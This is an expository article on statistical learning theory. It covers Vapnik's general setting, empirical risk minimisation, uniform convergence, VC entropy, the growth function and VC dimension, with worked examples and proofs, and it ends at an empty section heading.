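# Vapnik's general setting of learning and capacity as a measure of generalisation

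## What is Vapnik's general setting of learning?

Vapnik's general setting of learning is a mathematical formulation of learning from data. It has a set of candidate solutions and a loss that scores each candidate on each piece of data. The task is to find the candidate with the smallest expected loss under an unknown probability distribution, using only a finite sample from it. Recognising handwritten digits, fitting a curve to measurements, estimating a probability distribution and grouping unlabelled points into clusters are all instances of this problem. The Soviet mathematicians Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis worked out the foundations in the 1960s, and the field that grew from them is now called statistical learning theory.

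Much of that theory deals with the risk that a poor candidate scores well on the sample by luck. The richer the set of candidates, the more likely it is that some poor candidate will. *Capacity* is the general name for this richness.

### From a supervisor to a general loss

In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory*, Vapnik (2000) builds the setting from three components. A generator produces inputs x independently from a fixed distribution. A supervisor assigns each input an output y, drawn from a fixed conditional distribution given x. A learning machine chooses one function from a given set. In spam filtering, the generator is the stream of incoming mail, the supervisor is the user who marks messages as spam, and the machine is a program with a family of possible filters. The machine is given n pairs (x, y) but neither distribution. The aim is to choose a function whose outputs on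 new inputs are as close as possible to the supervisor's. The supervisor may give the same input different outputs on different occasions, and a fixed rule y = g(x) is a special case.

To measure closeness, Vapnik introduces a loss, a number that grows with the discrepancy between the supervisor's answer and the machine's, and takes its expected value over random pairs (x, y). The same approach works without a supervisor, as long as each candidate has a loss on each observation, so an observation can also be an unlabelled point. Vapnik therefore writes z for an observation of any kind and Q(z, α) for the loss on z of the candidate with index α. Later authors mostly write l(h, z) for the same quantity, where h is a *hypothesis*, the usual word for a candidate.

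A learning problem then consists of a space of possible examples z, a class H of hypotheses and a loss l(h, z). The learner knows all of these. The learner does not know the distribution P that generates the examples, and has only n independent draws z_1, …, z_n from it. The quantity to minimise over H is the *risk*,

R(h) = E l(h, z), with z drawn from P.

Nobody can compute this expectation without knowing P. What the learner can compute is the *empirical risk*, the average loss on the sample:

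R_n(h) = (1/n) [l(h, z_1) + … + l(h, z_n)].

*Empirical risk minimisation* (ERM) is the rule of choosing a hypothesis with the smallest empirical risk. Two differences measure how well such a choice turns out. The *generalisation gap* of a hypothesis is its risk minus its empirical risk, R(h) − R_n(h). The *excess risk* of the chosen hypothesis is its risk minus the lowest risk in H. A learner that ignores the data and always returns the same bad hypothesis will have a gap near zero on a large sample but a large excess risk. Excess risk is also relative to the class, so it can be zero when every hypothesis in H is useless. Terms vary slightly between authors. *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (2026), for instance, has the same set-up but uses "population loss" for risk and "generalization error" for the expected gap.

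Each hypothesis h determines a function z ↦ l(h, z), and the set of all these functions is the *loss class*. Capacity is a property of this class. Once we have the loss class, we can forget whether the hypotheses were classifiers or cluster centres, because the remaining problem is to estimate the means of all its functions from one sample.

### A small example

Suppose labels are 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4, whatever the input. The class contains two hypotheses, "always answer 1" and "always answer 0", and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Their risks are 0.4 and 0.6, so "always answer 1" is the better hypothesis.

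Now suppose a sample of five is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. "Always 1" is wrong three times, so its empirical risk is 0.6, and "always 0" is wrong twice, so its empirical risk is 0.4. ERM picks "always 0". The generalisation gap of "always 0" is its risk minus its empirical risk, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Its excess risk is its risk minus the risk of "always 1", which is also 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Zeros are in the majority in about 32% of samples of five, but in only about 2% of samples of 101.

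A moderate sample fixes the problem when there are two hypotheses, but adding more makes it worse again. Suppose the input space is very large and we add 100 rules, each made by tossing a fair coin to label every input before seeing any data. Each rule has a risk of about 0.5 and a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five labels in the sample. The chance that at least one of them has an empirical risk of zero is therefore 1 − (31/32)^100, or about 96%. ERM will then almost always return one of these rules, with an empirical risk of zero and a gap of about 0.5.

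### How the choice of loss gives the familiar tasks

Vapnik's own examples are classification, regression and density estimation. *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) adds k-means clustering and stochastic convex optimisation, and *Learning with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Lei and Fienberg, 2016) adds variants of principal component analysis, matrix factorisation and topic models. The table's row for principal components gives the ordinary version, without the penalties used in the sparse and robust variants.

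| Task | Example z | Hypothesis h | Loss l(h, z) | What the risk measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary classification | input x with label y, 0 or 1 | function from inputs to {0, 1} | 1 if h(x) ≠ y, otherwise 0 | probability of a wrong label |
| Regression | input x with real number y | real-valued function | (h(x) − y)² | mean squared prediction error |
| Density estimation | point z | probability density | −log h(z) | divergence of h from the true density, plus a constant |
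| k-means clustering | point z | set of k centres | squared distance from z to the nearest centre in h | mean squared distance of a new point to its centre |
| Principal components | vector z | projection onto an r-dimensional subspace | ‖hz − z‖² | mean squared reconstruction error |
| Stochastic convex optimisation | random circumstance z | point in a bounded convex set | any function that is convex in h and does not change too steeply with h | expected cost of the decision |

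The last row has little to do with prediction. A shopkeeper faces a problem of this form when she must choose an order h before she knows the demand z, and she loses money on both unsold stock and missed sales.

In the unsupervised rows, the loss often contains a small minimisation. For k-means, this is the search for the nearest centre. In dictionary learning, which Wang and colleagues also include, the hypothesis is a collection of building blocks, and the loss on z is the error of the best approximation to z by a sparse combination of those blocks. Each example still gets one number, so the setting applies unchanged. However, the choice of loss determines what "good" means. A low k-means risk means that the k centres summarise new points well, but the data may not have k real groups.

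A single task also allows different choices of loss. For linear classifiers with labels +1 and −1, a common alternative to counting errors is the hinge loss max{0, 1 − y⟨x, h⟩}, where ⟨x, h⟩ is the inner product of the input x and the weight vector h. The hinge loss is convex in h, which makes it easier to minimise, but it defines a different learning problem, which may have a different best hypothesis.

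### Least squares and maximum likelihood as ERM

Two of the oldest methods in statistics come out as ERM when we put the right loss into the formula for R_n. With squared loss, the empirical risk is

R_n(h) = (1/n) Σ (h(x_i) − y_i)²,

and minimising it is the method of least squares. The corresponding risk splits into two parts. If f(x) is the mean of y for a given x (the regression function), then

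E (h(x) − y)² = E (h(x) − f(x))² + E (f(x) − y)².

The second part does not depend on h, so minimising the risk means finding f if f is in the class, and otherwise finding the hypothesis nearest to f in mean square.

With the loss −log h(z), the empirical risk is −(1/n) Σ log h(z_i). Minimising it is maximum likelihood, because it maximises the product h(z_1) · … · h(z_n), the probability density that h assigns to the whole sample. The risk equals the entropy of P plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to h, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Here too the learner cannot influence part of the risk, because the entropy is the same for every h.

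Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* gives a less obvious case, in which the hypotheses are constants and only the losses on examples near a fixed point x₀ count. For labels 0 and 1, ERM then returns the majority label among the neighbours of x₀, which is the nearest-neighbour method.

This generality is useful because a theorem about ERM for general l(h, z) applies to each of these methods, provided the loss meets the theorem's conditions. Those conditions can be restrictive. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that the loss is bounded, which in density estimation requires every candidate density to stay above some positive constant at every point.

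### What the setting assumes

The setting assumes almost nothing about the distribution P. This broke with the older statistical practice of R. A. Fisher, in which the statistician knew the form of the distribution and estimated a few parameters. The setting's strong assumptions are about how the examples are generated.

The basic setting assumes that the examples are independent. A thousand consecutive frames of one video contain far less information than a thousand unrelated pictures, but the formulas above do not account for the difference. The setting also assumes that the learner's choices do not affect what happens next or what the learner sees. This excludes, for example, a bank that finds out whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan.

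The setting assumes that P stays fixed, so future examples come from the same distribution as the sample. If P changes, more data may not help, because older examples go out of date and there may be too few recent ones. *Nonparametric Density Estimation under Distribution Drift* (2023) considers a distribution that may move by up to Δ between one example and the next, and a class of 0/1 functions that can label some set of k points in every possible way, but no larger set. For large enough samples, the worst-case error of any method is at least of order (kΔ)^(1/3). With k = 10 and Δ = 0.0001, that is about 0.1, up to a constant factor, however many examples the learner collects.

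The learner also knows the loss. In medical diagnosis, for example, someone has already assigned a number to each kind of mistake. The theory does not cover how to choose these numbers, and a hypothesis with low risk under the wrong loss may be of little use.

### What does not fit directly

Some natural objectives are not averages of a loss on single examples, and ranking is the standard case. In *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2018) define the risk of a ranking rule as the probability that it puts two random items in the wrong order, so the loss takes two examples. *Doing well with less! On Sampling Techniques for Empirical Pairwise Loss Estimation/Minimization* (2026) describes a similar objective in metric learning, where the goal is a distance that makes items with the same label close and items with different labels far apart.

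The obvious estimate of such a risk is the average loss over all pairs in the sample. A thousand examples give 499,500 pairs, but these are not independent observations, because each example occurs in 999 of them. *On Gossip Algorithms for Machine Learning with Pairwise Objectives* (2026) presents this dependence as the trade-off for the estimate's low variance. Splitting the sample into 500 disjoint pairs and treating each pair as one example z returns the problem to the general setting. Although this uses only 500 of the 499,500 pairs, Clémençon and colleagues show that the basic guarantees for ERM are the same as for the full average. Under additional conditions on the noise, the lower variance of the full average yields faster rates.

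Total variation distance fits the setting even less well. For two distributions P and Q, it is the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A. No per-example loss reproduces it, although it would be a sensible way to score a density estimate. Suppose the domain has two points, and let p be the true probability of the first. A candidate that gives this point probability a is at distance |p − a|. If total variation were a risk, even up to a term common to all candidates, the difference between two candidates, |p − a| − |p − b|, would be a straight line in p, because expectations are linear in the distribution. But when 0 < a < b < 1, the difference is constant for p below a, rises between a and b, and is constant again above b, so it is not a straight line.

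The learner also can't estimate the distances and choose the smallest. Bousquet, Kane and Moran (2019), in *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation*, note that estimating the total variation distance to an unknown distribution takes a number of examples that grows with the size of the domain, so no finite sample is enough on an infinite domain. Choosing well is still possible. With two candidates, the learner can take the event A on which the first has the higher density, and pick the candidate whose probability for A is closer to the observed frequency. Yannis Yatracos's argument shows that, for any finite set of candidates, a method of this type comes within a factor of 3 of the smallest distance, plus a small error that vanishes as n grows. The method replaces the distance with a few frequencies, which are averages over examples. Bousquet and colleagues prove that the best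 possible factor is 3 if the answer must be one of the candidates, and 2 if it need not be.

That last result also relies on letting the output lie outside H, which the general setting, in its strict form, does not allow. Wang and colleagues note that their version excludes such "improper" learning, as well as losses that take the whole data set as input at once.

### Where the setting came from

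Vapnik traces the subject to the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's program of the early 1960s that learned to separate two categories by adjusting the weights of artificial neurons. In 1962 Albert Novikoff proved that, if some hyperplane separates the training data with a margin, the perceptron finds a separating hyperplane after finitely many corrections. By Vapnik's account, many researchers concluded that making few training errors was obviously sufficient for generalisation, while he and Chervonenkis thought this claim needed justification. By 1968 the two had found conditions under which observed error frequencies converge to the true probabilities simultaneously for all hypotheses in a class (uniform convergence), and they published full proofs in 1971. The extension from 0/1 functions to real-valued ones followed between 1976 and 1981.

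According to Vapnik (1999), in *An Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, statistical learning theory remained purely theoretical until the mid-1990s, when it led to a practical algorithm, the support vector machine. Vapnik's 1995 book presented the general setting without proofs for a wide readership, and his longer 1998 book supplied the proofs.

Meanwhile, in computer science, Leslie Valiant's 1984 "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model dealt with learning a 0/1 function from examples and required a guarantee that holds for every distribution of inputs. In 1992 David Haussler used statistical decision theory to combine the two lines of work. He allowed arbitrary losses and noisy outcomes, and counted learning as successful if the risk came close to the lowest in the class, rather than close to zero. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the resulting definition in its general form.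 A problem is *learnable* if there are a learning rule and a sequence ε(n) that tends to zero such that, for every distribution P, the rule's expected excess risk on n examples is at most ε(n).

The same sequence must work for every P. A rule that eventually succeeds on each distribution, but arbitrarily slowly on some, does not qualify, because a learner who does not know P could never tell how much data is enough. The number of examples that suffices for a given accuracy and confidence is the *sample complexity* of the problem. A bound on the expected excess risk gives a crude bound on the sample complexity. By Markov's inequality, if the expectation is at most ε(n), then the excess risk is at most ε(n)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ.

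## When does minimising the average training loss succeed, and what is capacity?

ERM succeeds when empirical risk is close to risk for every hypothesis in the class at once. Given enough data, the law of large numbers guarantees this for a single hypothesis fixed before the data arrive. For a whole class, it depends on how many really different hypotheses the class contains, and measures of capacity are ways of counting them.

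### The bound for a finite class

Suppose that every loss lies between 0 and B. For a hypothesis h fixed in advance, the losses on the sample are independent draws with mean R(h), and Hoeffding's inequality limits how often their average strays from that mean:

P(|R(h) − R_n(h)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²/B²).

The inequality does not cover the hypothesis that ERM returns, because that hypothesis depends on the same data. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008) give an extreme example in *Statistical Learning Theory*. Inputs are uniform on [0, 1], and the correct label is 1 from 0.5 upwards and 0 below. One rule outputs the stored label for each training input and 1 for every other input. Its empirical risk is zero, so ERM may return it if the class contains it, but it is wrong on half of new inputs.

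For a class of M hypotheses, the repair is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Adding up M copies of Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(|R(h) − R_n(h)| ≥ ε for some h in H) ≤ 2M exp(−2nε²/B²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε turns this into a guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

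|R(h) − R_n(h)| ≤ B · √( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) ).

Take n = 1,000, δ = 0.05 and B = 1. The gap for a single hypothesis is at most about 0.043. The bound is about 0.073 for M = 1,000 and about 0.094 for M = 1,000,000. This thousandfold increase in M raises the bound by less than a third because M enters only through its logarithm. The sample size matters more, since quadrupling it halves the bound.

The union bound holds however the hypotheses are related, but it is loose when many of them make nearly the same mistakes, because it then adds the probability of almost the same event many times.

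### Why uniform convergence makes ERM work

Let ĥ be the hypothesis that ERM returns and h* the best one in the class. (If no hypothesis attains the lowest risk, take one that comes as close as we like.) The excess risk splits into three parts:

R(ĥ) − R(h*) = [R(ĥ) − R_n(ĥ)] + [R_n(ĥ) − R_n(h*)] + [R_n(h*) − R(h*)].

The middle part is never positive, because ĥ has the smallest empirical risk. Each of the other two parts is at most the largest gap in the class, in absolute value, so the excess risk is at most twice that gap. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses and 1,000 examples, the excess risk is at most about 0.146 with probability 95%.

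*Uniform convergence* is the property that the largest gap tends to zero in probability, so that for every ε > 0

P( sup |R(h) − R_n(h)| > ε ) → 0 as n → ∞,

where the supremum (in effect, the maximum) runs over all h in H. A finite class with bounded losses always has this property, and whenever a class has it, the excess risk of ERM tends to zero.

The same decomposition shows that ERM needs only a slightly weaker condition, *one-sided* uniform convergence. This requires that, for any fixed ε > 0, the probability that the supremum of R(h) − R_n(h), without the absolute value, exceeds ε tends to zero. The last part of the decomposition involves only h*, which does not depend on the data, so it tends to zero by the ordinary law of large numbers. The first part requires control over the whole class, but only against hypotheses whose risk is higher than their empirical risk. A hypothesis whose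 empirical risk is higher than its risk does no harm unless it is h*.

### The key theorem and the word "strict"

According to Vapnik, whether uniform convergence is also necessary for ERM to succeed remained an open question from 1968 to 1989. Uniform convergence is a property of the whole class, but it seemed possible that ERM's success depended only on the hypotheses close to the best one.

Vapnik calls ERM *consistent*, for a given class and distribution, if both the risk and the empirical risk of ĥ converge in probability to the lowest risk in the class. Under this definition, no measure of the richness of a class can determine whether ERM is consistent, because adding one hypothesis can make ERM consistent on any class where it fails, however rich. If the added hypothesis has a lower loss than every other hypothesis on every example, ERM always returns it. It also has the lowest risk,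 so ERM is now consistent, even though the rest of the class is unchanged.

This cannot happen in binary classification, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out. On any example, the loss of a classifier is 0 or 1. A very rich class contains many classifiers with no errors on the sample, and a newcomer can tie with them but cannot beat them. With general losses, though, Vapnik had to change the definition. ERM is *strictly* (or nontrivially) consistent if, for every number c,

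inf { R_n(h) : R(h) > c } → inf { R(h) : R(h) > c } in probability.

We discard all hypotheses with a risk of c or less, and the lowest empirical risk among the rest must still converge to their lowest risk. Some value of c removes the dominating hypothesis, so convergence then depends on the others.

The key theorem of learning theory, which Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1989, is that strict consistency of ERM is equivalent to one-sided uniform convergence, provided that the risks in the class are bounded. To see why strict consistency requires uniform convergence, suppose that, however large the sample, there is a substantial probability that some hypothesis has an empirical risk more than ε below its risk. We can cut the range of possible risks into finitely many slices of width ε/2. At least one slice must repeatedly contain such a hypothesis as the sample grows. Let c be its lower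 edge. Among the hypotheses with risk above c, the lowest empirical risk then keeps falling below c − ε/2, which contradicts strict consistency.

Vapnik concludes that any theory of ERM has to be a worst-case analysis, and that the "real-case" theories some researchers hoped for around 1990 are impossible for ERM. He is right if "worst case" means the worst hypothesis in the class under a fixed distribution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the equivalence holds for each distribution separately, so the theorem does not rule out a more favourable analysis for favourable distributions. The theorem also concerns strict consistency, while a user of ERM only wants a low risk, and some nontrivial problems are learnable without uniform convergence.

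### Counting patterns instead of hypotheses

Most classes of interest are infinite, and the finite-class bound is vacuous when M = ∞. But an infinite class can still be very simple. For example, the threshold rules on a line output 1 if x ≤ a and 0 otherwise, with one rule for every real number a. A rule's outputs on a sample depend only on how many of the inputs lie at or below a. With n distinct inputs this number can be 0, 1, …, n, so the class produces n + 1 patterns of outputs. On five inputs in increasing order, these are 00000, 10000, 11000, 11100, 11110 and 11111, out of 32 possible patterns.

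This suggests counting patterns. For a loss with values 0 and 1, let N_n be the number of distinct vectors (l(h, z_1), …, l(h, z_n)) that we get as h runs through the class. In classification this equals the number of distinct patterns of answers, because each label only determines whether an answer of 1 counts as right or wrong. N_n is at most 2^n. It depends on the sample, so it is random, and there are three standard ways to summarise it:

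- The *VC entropy* is E ln N_n, the average of the logarithm.
- The *annealed VC entropy* is ln E N_n, the logarithm of the average.
- The *growth function* is Π(n) = max N_n, with the maximum over all possible samples of size n. Vapnik's book uses this name for ln Π(n).

The first two depend on the distribution P and the growth function does not. They always satisfy

E ln N_n ≤ ln E N_n ≤ ln Π(n) ≤ n ln 2.

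The first inequality holds because the logarithm is concave (Jensen's inequality), and the second because an average cannot exceed a maximum.

For thresholds and a continuous distribution of inputs, the first three quantities are all ln(n + 1). They can differ for the class of *memorisers*, rules that answer 1 except on some finite list of inputs, where they answer 0. On n distinct inputs, memorisers produce all 2^n patterns. Suppose that half of all inputs are exactly 0 and the rest are uniform on [0, 1]. A memoriser must give the same answer to every 0 in the sample, which reduces the number of patterns. For large n, the VC entropy is about 0.35 per example, the annealed entropy about 0.41, and ln Π(n) is 0.69 per example. The annealed entropy is higher than the VC entropy because a few samples have unusually many distinct inputs, and their very large N_n raises the average of N_n.

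### The ghost sample

We want to replace M in the union bound with the number of patterns. We can't do this directly because the gap contains R(h), which depends on how h behaves everywhere, so two hypotheses with the same pattern on the sample may have very different risks.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, replace R(h) with R′_n(h), the average loss on a second, imaginary sample of n independent examples from P. Later authors call this sample the *ghost sample* because nobody has to collect it. For 0/1 losses the argument goes as follows.

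1. Suppose that some hypothesis h₀ has a gap larger than ε on the real sample. The ghost sample played no part in singling out h₀, so Chebyshev's inequality applies. If n ≥ 2/ε², then R′_n(h₀) is within ε/2 of R(h₀) with probability at least 1/2, and in that case R_n(h₀) and R′_n(h₀) differ by at least ε/2. The probability of a large gap is therefore at most twice the probability that some hypothesis has such different averages on the two samples.
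2. The two averages depend only on the losses on 2n examples, and the class produces at most Π(2n) patterns there.
3. All 2n examples come from the same distribution, so every way of dividing them into a real and a ghost half is equally likely. For one fixed pattern, a difference between the halves is pure luck of the division, as when someone deals a pack with a fixed number of red cards into two hands. The probability of a difference of ε/2 or more is at most 2 exp(−ε²n/8).
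4. The union bound over the patterns, together with the factor of 2 from the first step, gives

P( sup |R(h) − R_n(h)| > ε ) ≤ 4 Π(2n) exp(−ε²n/8).

For thresholds, Π(2n) = 2n + 1, so the right-hand side tends to zero. This recovers the theorem that Glivenko and Cantelli proved in the 1930s, that the fraction of the sample at or below a converges to the true probability for all a simultaneously.

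The bound is loose, however. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the gap for thresholds is about 0.31, and it takes about 11,500 examples to bring it down to 0.1. Much of the looseness comes from crude constants. Vapnik's book has a version with ε² in place of ε²/8, which gives about 0.11 for the same 1,000 examples. That version also replaces ln Π(2n) with the annealed entropy for 2n examples. The annealed entropy appears because the union bound for a particular double sample has N_2n terms, and averaging over double samples leaves E N_2n.

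In both versions, the bound multiplies a number of patterns by a factor that shrinks exponentially with n. The bound tends to zero for every ε if the logarithm of the number of patterns grows more slowly than n.

### Real-valued losses

With squared loss, for instance, infinitely many hypotheses usually give infinitely many different vectors of losses, so counting exact patterns is useless. Vapnik instead counts the vectors up to a tolerance ε. If all losses lie between A and B, the vectors (l(h, z_1), …, l(h, z_n)) form a set inside an n-dimensional cube. An *ε-net* is a subset of these vectors such that every vector in the set is within ε of some vector in the subset in every coordinate. Let N_n(ε) be the size of the smallest ε-net. The VC entropy is then E ln N_n(ε).

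Suppose the outputs y lie in [0, 1] and each hypothesis predicts a constant h in [0, 1] for every input, with loss (h − y)². Changing h by 0.05 changes the loss by at most 0.1, whatever y is. The ten constants 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95 therefore give a 0.1-net on every sample, so the VC entropy for ε = 0.1 is at most ln 10. For 0/1 losses and ε < 1, two vectors are within ε of each other only if they are equal, so the definition reduces to counting patterns.

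In 1981 Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that bounded losses have two-sided uniform convergence if and only if E ln N_n(ε)/n tends to zero for every ε > 0. (This and the corresponding result for 0/1 losses require some technical conditions of measurability.)

### The three milestones

Vapnik summarises the theory for 0/1 losses in three conditions, which he calls milestones. Convergence is *fast* in his sense if, for some constant c > 0 and all sufficiently large n, the probability that the excess risk of ERM exceeds ε is below exp(−cε²n).

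| Condition | What it gives | For which P | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| E ln N_n / n → 0 | ERM is consistent | the given P | for two-sided uniform convergence yes, for ERM no |
| ln E N_n / n → 0 | ERM is consistent and converges fast | the given P | for two-sided uniform convergence yes, for ERM no |
| ln Π(n) / n → 0 | ERM is consistent and converges fast | every P | yes, if one rate must hold for every P |

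The first condition is sufficient for the consistency of ERM but not necessary. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that it is necessary and sufficient for two-sided uniform convergence. Vapnik's 1999 overview also calls it necessary and sufficient for the consistency of ERM, but his book correctly calls it only sufficient. The memorisers are a counterexample to necessity when inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the correct label is always 1. Every memoriser then has a risk of zero, because a new input has probability zero of being on its finite list, so ERM is consistent. But for any sample, some memoriser has all n inputs on its list and an empirical risk of 1, so two-sided uniform convergence fails, and E ln N_n / n stays at ln 2. One-sided convergence holds, because no memoriser's risk exceeds its empirical risk. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf's short version of the key theorem uses two-sided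 convergence and omits "strict". The example also contradicts that version if we read it as a claim about a single distribution.

One-sided convergence holds exactly when we can replace each loss function with another that is nowhere larger and has almost the same mean, so that the new class has an entropy that is small compared with n. For the memorisers in this example, we can replace every loss function with the constant 0, which reduces the entropy to zero.

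The first condition fails if E ln N_n / n tends to a positive limit. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that there is then a region of the example space, with positive probability, in which the class produces every possible pattern on almost every sample. For the memorisers, when half of the inputs are 0, this region is everything except the input 0. If the limit is ln 2, the class can fit almost any sample perfectly, so an empirical risk of zero is no evidence of a low risk. Vapnik compares such a class to a theory that is unfalsifiable in Karl Popper's sense, such as an astrology that can explain any weather.

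The second condition looks stronger than the first, and Vapnik left open whether it is necessary for fast convergence. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (1999), in *A sharp concentration inequality with applications*, showed that

ln E N_n ≤ (1/ln 2) · E ln N_n.

The annealed entropy is thus never more than about 1.44 times the VC entropy. If either is negligible compared with n, so is the other, so the first two milestones are equivalent. Boucheron and colleagues conclude that the second condition is necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent and fast. The equivalence is exact for two-sided uniform convergence, but the memorisers with constant labels are again an exception for ERM itself, because it has no excess risk there at any sample size.

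Their work also yields a bound that the learner can compute without knowing P, by counting the patterns on the actual sample. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R(ĥ) ≤ R_n(ĥ) + √(6 ln N_n / n) + 5 √(ln(2/δ) / n).

For thresholds and δ = 0.05, the two added terms come to about 0.51 with 1,000 examples, which is too large to be useful, and about 0.06 with 100,000.

Even when convergence is fast, the exponential decay may start only at an enormous n, and where it starts depends on P. Suppose that the inputs are natural numbers, such as customer numbers, and that the class consists of the memorisers. For any fixed P, repeats become more common as the sample grows, and the number of distinct inputs divided by n tends to zero. The first two conditions hold, so ERM is consistent for every P. But for any n, we can choose P to be uniform on the numbers from 1 to 100n. A sample of size n then covers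 at most 1% of the inputs, and the answers on the rest have nothing to do with the data, so n examples are far too few.

The third condition excludes this class, because its growth function is 2^n. Vapnik describes the condition as necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent for any distribution, but the customer numbers show that ERM can be consistent for each distribution separately without it. The condition is necessary when a single rate must hold for all distributions, as in the definition of learnability. *On Learnability, Complexity and Stability* (Villa, Rosasco and Poggio, 2013) lists four properties of a binary classification problem that are equivalent under this definition: some rule learns it, ERM learns it, uniform convergence holds at a rate common to all distributions, and the VC dimension is finite. The VC dimension is the largest number of points on which the class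 produces every pattern.

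## What is the VC dimension, and how is it used to control capacity?

A class of 0/1 functions *shatters* a set of points if its functions produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s on them. The *VC dimension* d of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest one. The threshold rules from the previous section have dimension 1. They shatter any single point, but they can't shatter two points because no threshold rule assigns 0 to the smaller and 1 to the larger.

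A class has VC dimension at least d if it shatters some set of d points, even if it fails to shatter other sets of that size. To show that the dimension is exactly d, we must also prove that the class shatters no set of d + 1 points. For a finite class of M functions, d is at most log₂ M, because shattering d points takes at least 2^d different functions.

### Why the growth function is either exponential or polynomial

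The growth function Π(n), the largest number of patterns on n points, equals 2^n as long as n ≤ d. Beyond that, the Sauer–Shelah bound applies:

Π(n) ≤ C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) ≤ (en/d)^d for n ≥ d,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf credit it to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah, who published it separately in 1971 and 1972.

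The growth function is therefore either 2^n for every n or at most a polynomial of degree d. It cannot grow at an intermediate rate such as 2^√n. With d = 11 and n = 20,000, the polynomial bound is about 4 × 10^40 patterns, out of roughly 10^6020 possible patterns.

The proof uses the stronger fact that any N distinct patterns on n points shatter at least N subsets of those points, counting the empty set as shattered. We prove this by induction on n. We divide the patterns into those that end in 0 and those that end in 1, and delete the last entry. Each group consists of distinct patterns on n − 1 points, so by the induction hypothesis it shatters at least as many subsets as it has members. If both groups shatter the same subset S, we have counted S twice, but the original patterns then shatter both S and S together with the last point, so the total is still at least N. A class of dimension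 d shatters only subsets of at most d points, and there are C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) of these.

For thresholds the first bound is exact, since C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) = n + 1.

### Half-spaces

A half-space classifier in k dimensions outputs 1 if ⟨w, x⟩ + b ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Its VC dimension is k + 1.

The class of linear classifiers in k dimensions, with weights w_i and bias b, shatters the set containing the origin and the k points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the rest 0. Setting b to ½ or −½ gives the desired answer at the origin, and then choosing each w_i so that w_i + b is ½ or −½ gives the desired answer at the i-th point.

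It cannot shatter any k + 2 points x_1, …, x_{k+2}. There are always numbers a_i, not all zero, with Σ a_i x_i = 0 and Σ a_i = 0, because these are only k + 1 linear equations in k + 2 unknowns. Every half-space then satisfies

Σ a_i (⟨w, x_i⟩ + b) = 0.

If the answer were 1 wherever a_i is positive and 0 wherever a_i is negative, no term of the sum could be negative, and the terms with negative a_i would be strictly positive, so the sum could not be zero. For the corners of a square, the a_i are 1, −1, 1, −1 in order around the square, so the impossible pattern gives opposite corners the same answer and neighbouring corners different ones.

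### Why capacity is not the number of parameters

The class of half-spaces with k weights and one offset has VC dimension k + 1, the same as its number of parameters. This equality does not hold for all classes. Vapnik gives the example of functions that return 1 if sin(ωx) is positive and 0 otherwise, a class with a single parameter ω and infinite VC dimension.

The class shatters the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on, down to 10^(−n), for any n. To obtain the labels y_1, …, y_n, take

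ω = π (1 + Σ (1 − y_i) 10^i).

For the labels 1, 0, 1, this gives ω = 101π. Then sin(10.1π) is positive, sin(1.01π) is negative and sin(0.101π) is positive, as required. In general, the decimal digits of ω/π store the labels, and multiplying by 10^(−i) moves the i-th digit to the place where it determines the sign.

The sine classifier cannot shatter every set of points. On x, 2x, 3x and 4x, no ω produces the labels 1, 1, 0, 1, because the first three labels force sin(4ωx) to be negative. The classifier's infinite VC dimension also requires unlimited precision in ω. If a computer stores ω in 64 bits, the class has at most 2^64 members, so its VC dimension is at most 64.

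The opposite case, many parameters and a small dimension, comes from separating hyperplanes with a *margin*. Suppose all inputs lie in a ball of radius r. A hyperplane with margin ρ classifies only the points at a distance of at least ρ from it, and gives no answer for points closer than that. For a set to count as shattered, every pattern must come from a hyperplane that keeps all the points at this distance. The VC dimension then satisfies

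d ≤ min(r²/ρ², k) + 1,

with r²/ρ² rounded up to a whole number. (Without the rounding, the bound fails for the corners of an equilateral triangle, which hyperplanes shatter with ρ = 0.75r.)

The argument is short for hyperplanes through the origin. Suppose they shatter m points with margin ρ. For every choice of signs y_i = ±1, some unit vector w has y_i⟨w, x_i⟩ ≥ ρ for all i. Adding up these inequalities gives

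mρ ≤ ⟨w, Σ y_i x_i⟩ ≤ ‖Σ y_i x_i‖.

If we choose each sign y_i by tossing a fair coin, the mean of ‖Σ y_i x_i‖² is Σ ‖x_i‖², which is at most mr². At least one choice of signs therefore gives ‖Σ y_i x_i‖² ≤ mr², so m²ρ² ≤ mr² and m ≤ r²/ρ².

If ρ is a tenth of r, the VC dimension is at most 101, even when the inputs have a million coordinates. Vapnik mentions a space of 10^13 dimensions in which a hyperplane has an estimated VC dimension of only about 1,000.

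Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* that the capacity of a class, unlike its number of parameters, does not depend on how we write the class down. Capacity is also a property of the class rather than of its members, so a class of only a few curves has a small capacity even if those curves are very wiggly.

### Vapnik's bound for bounded losses

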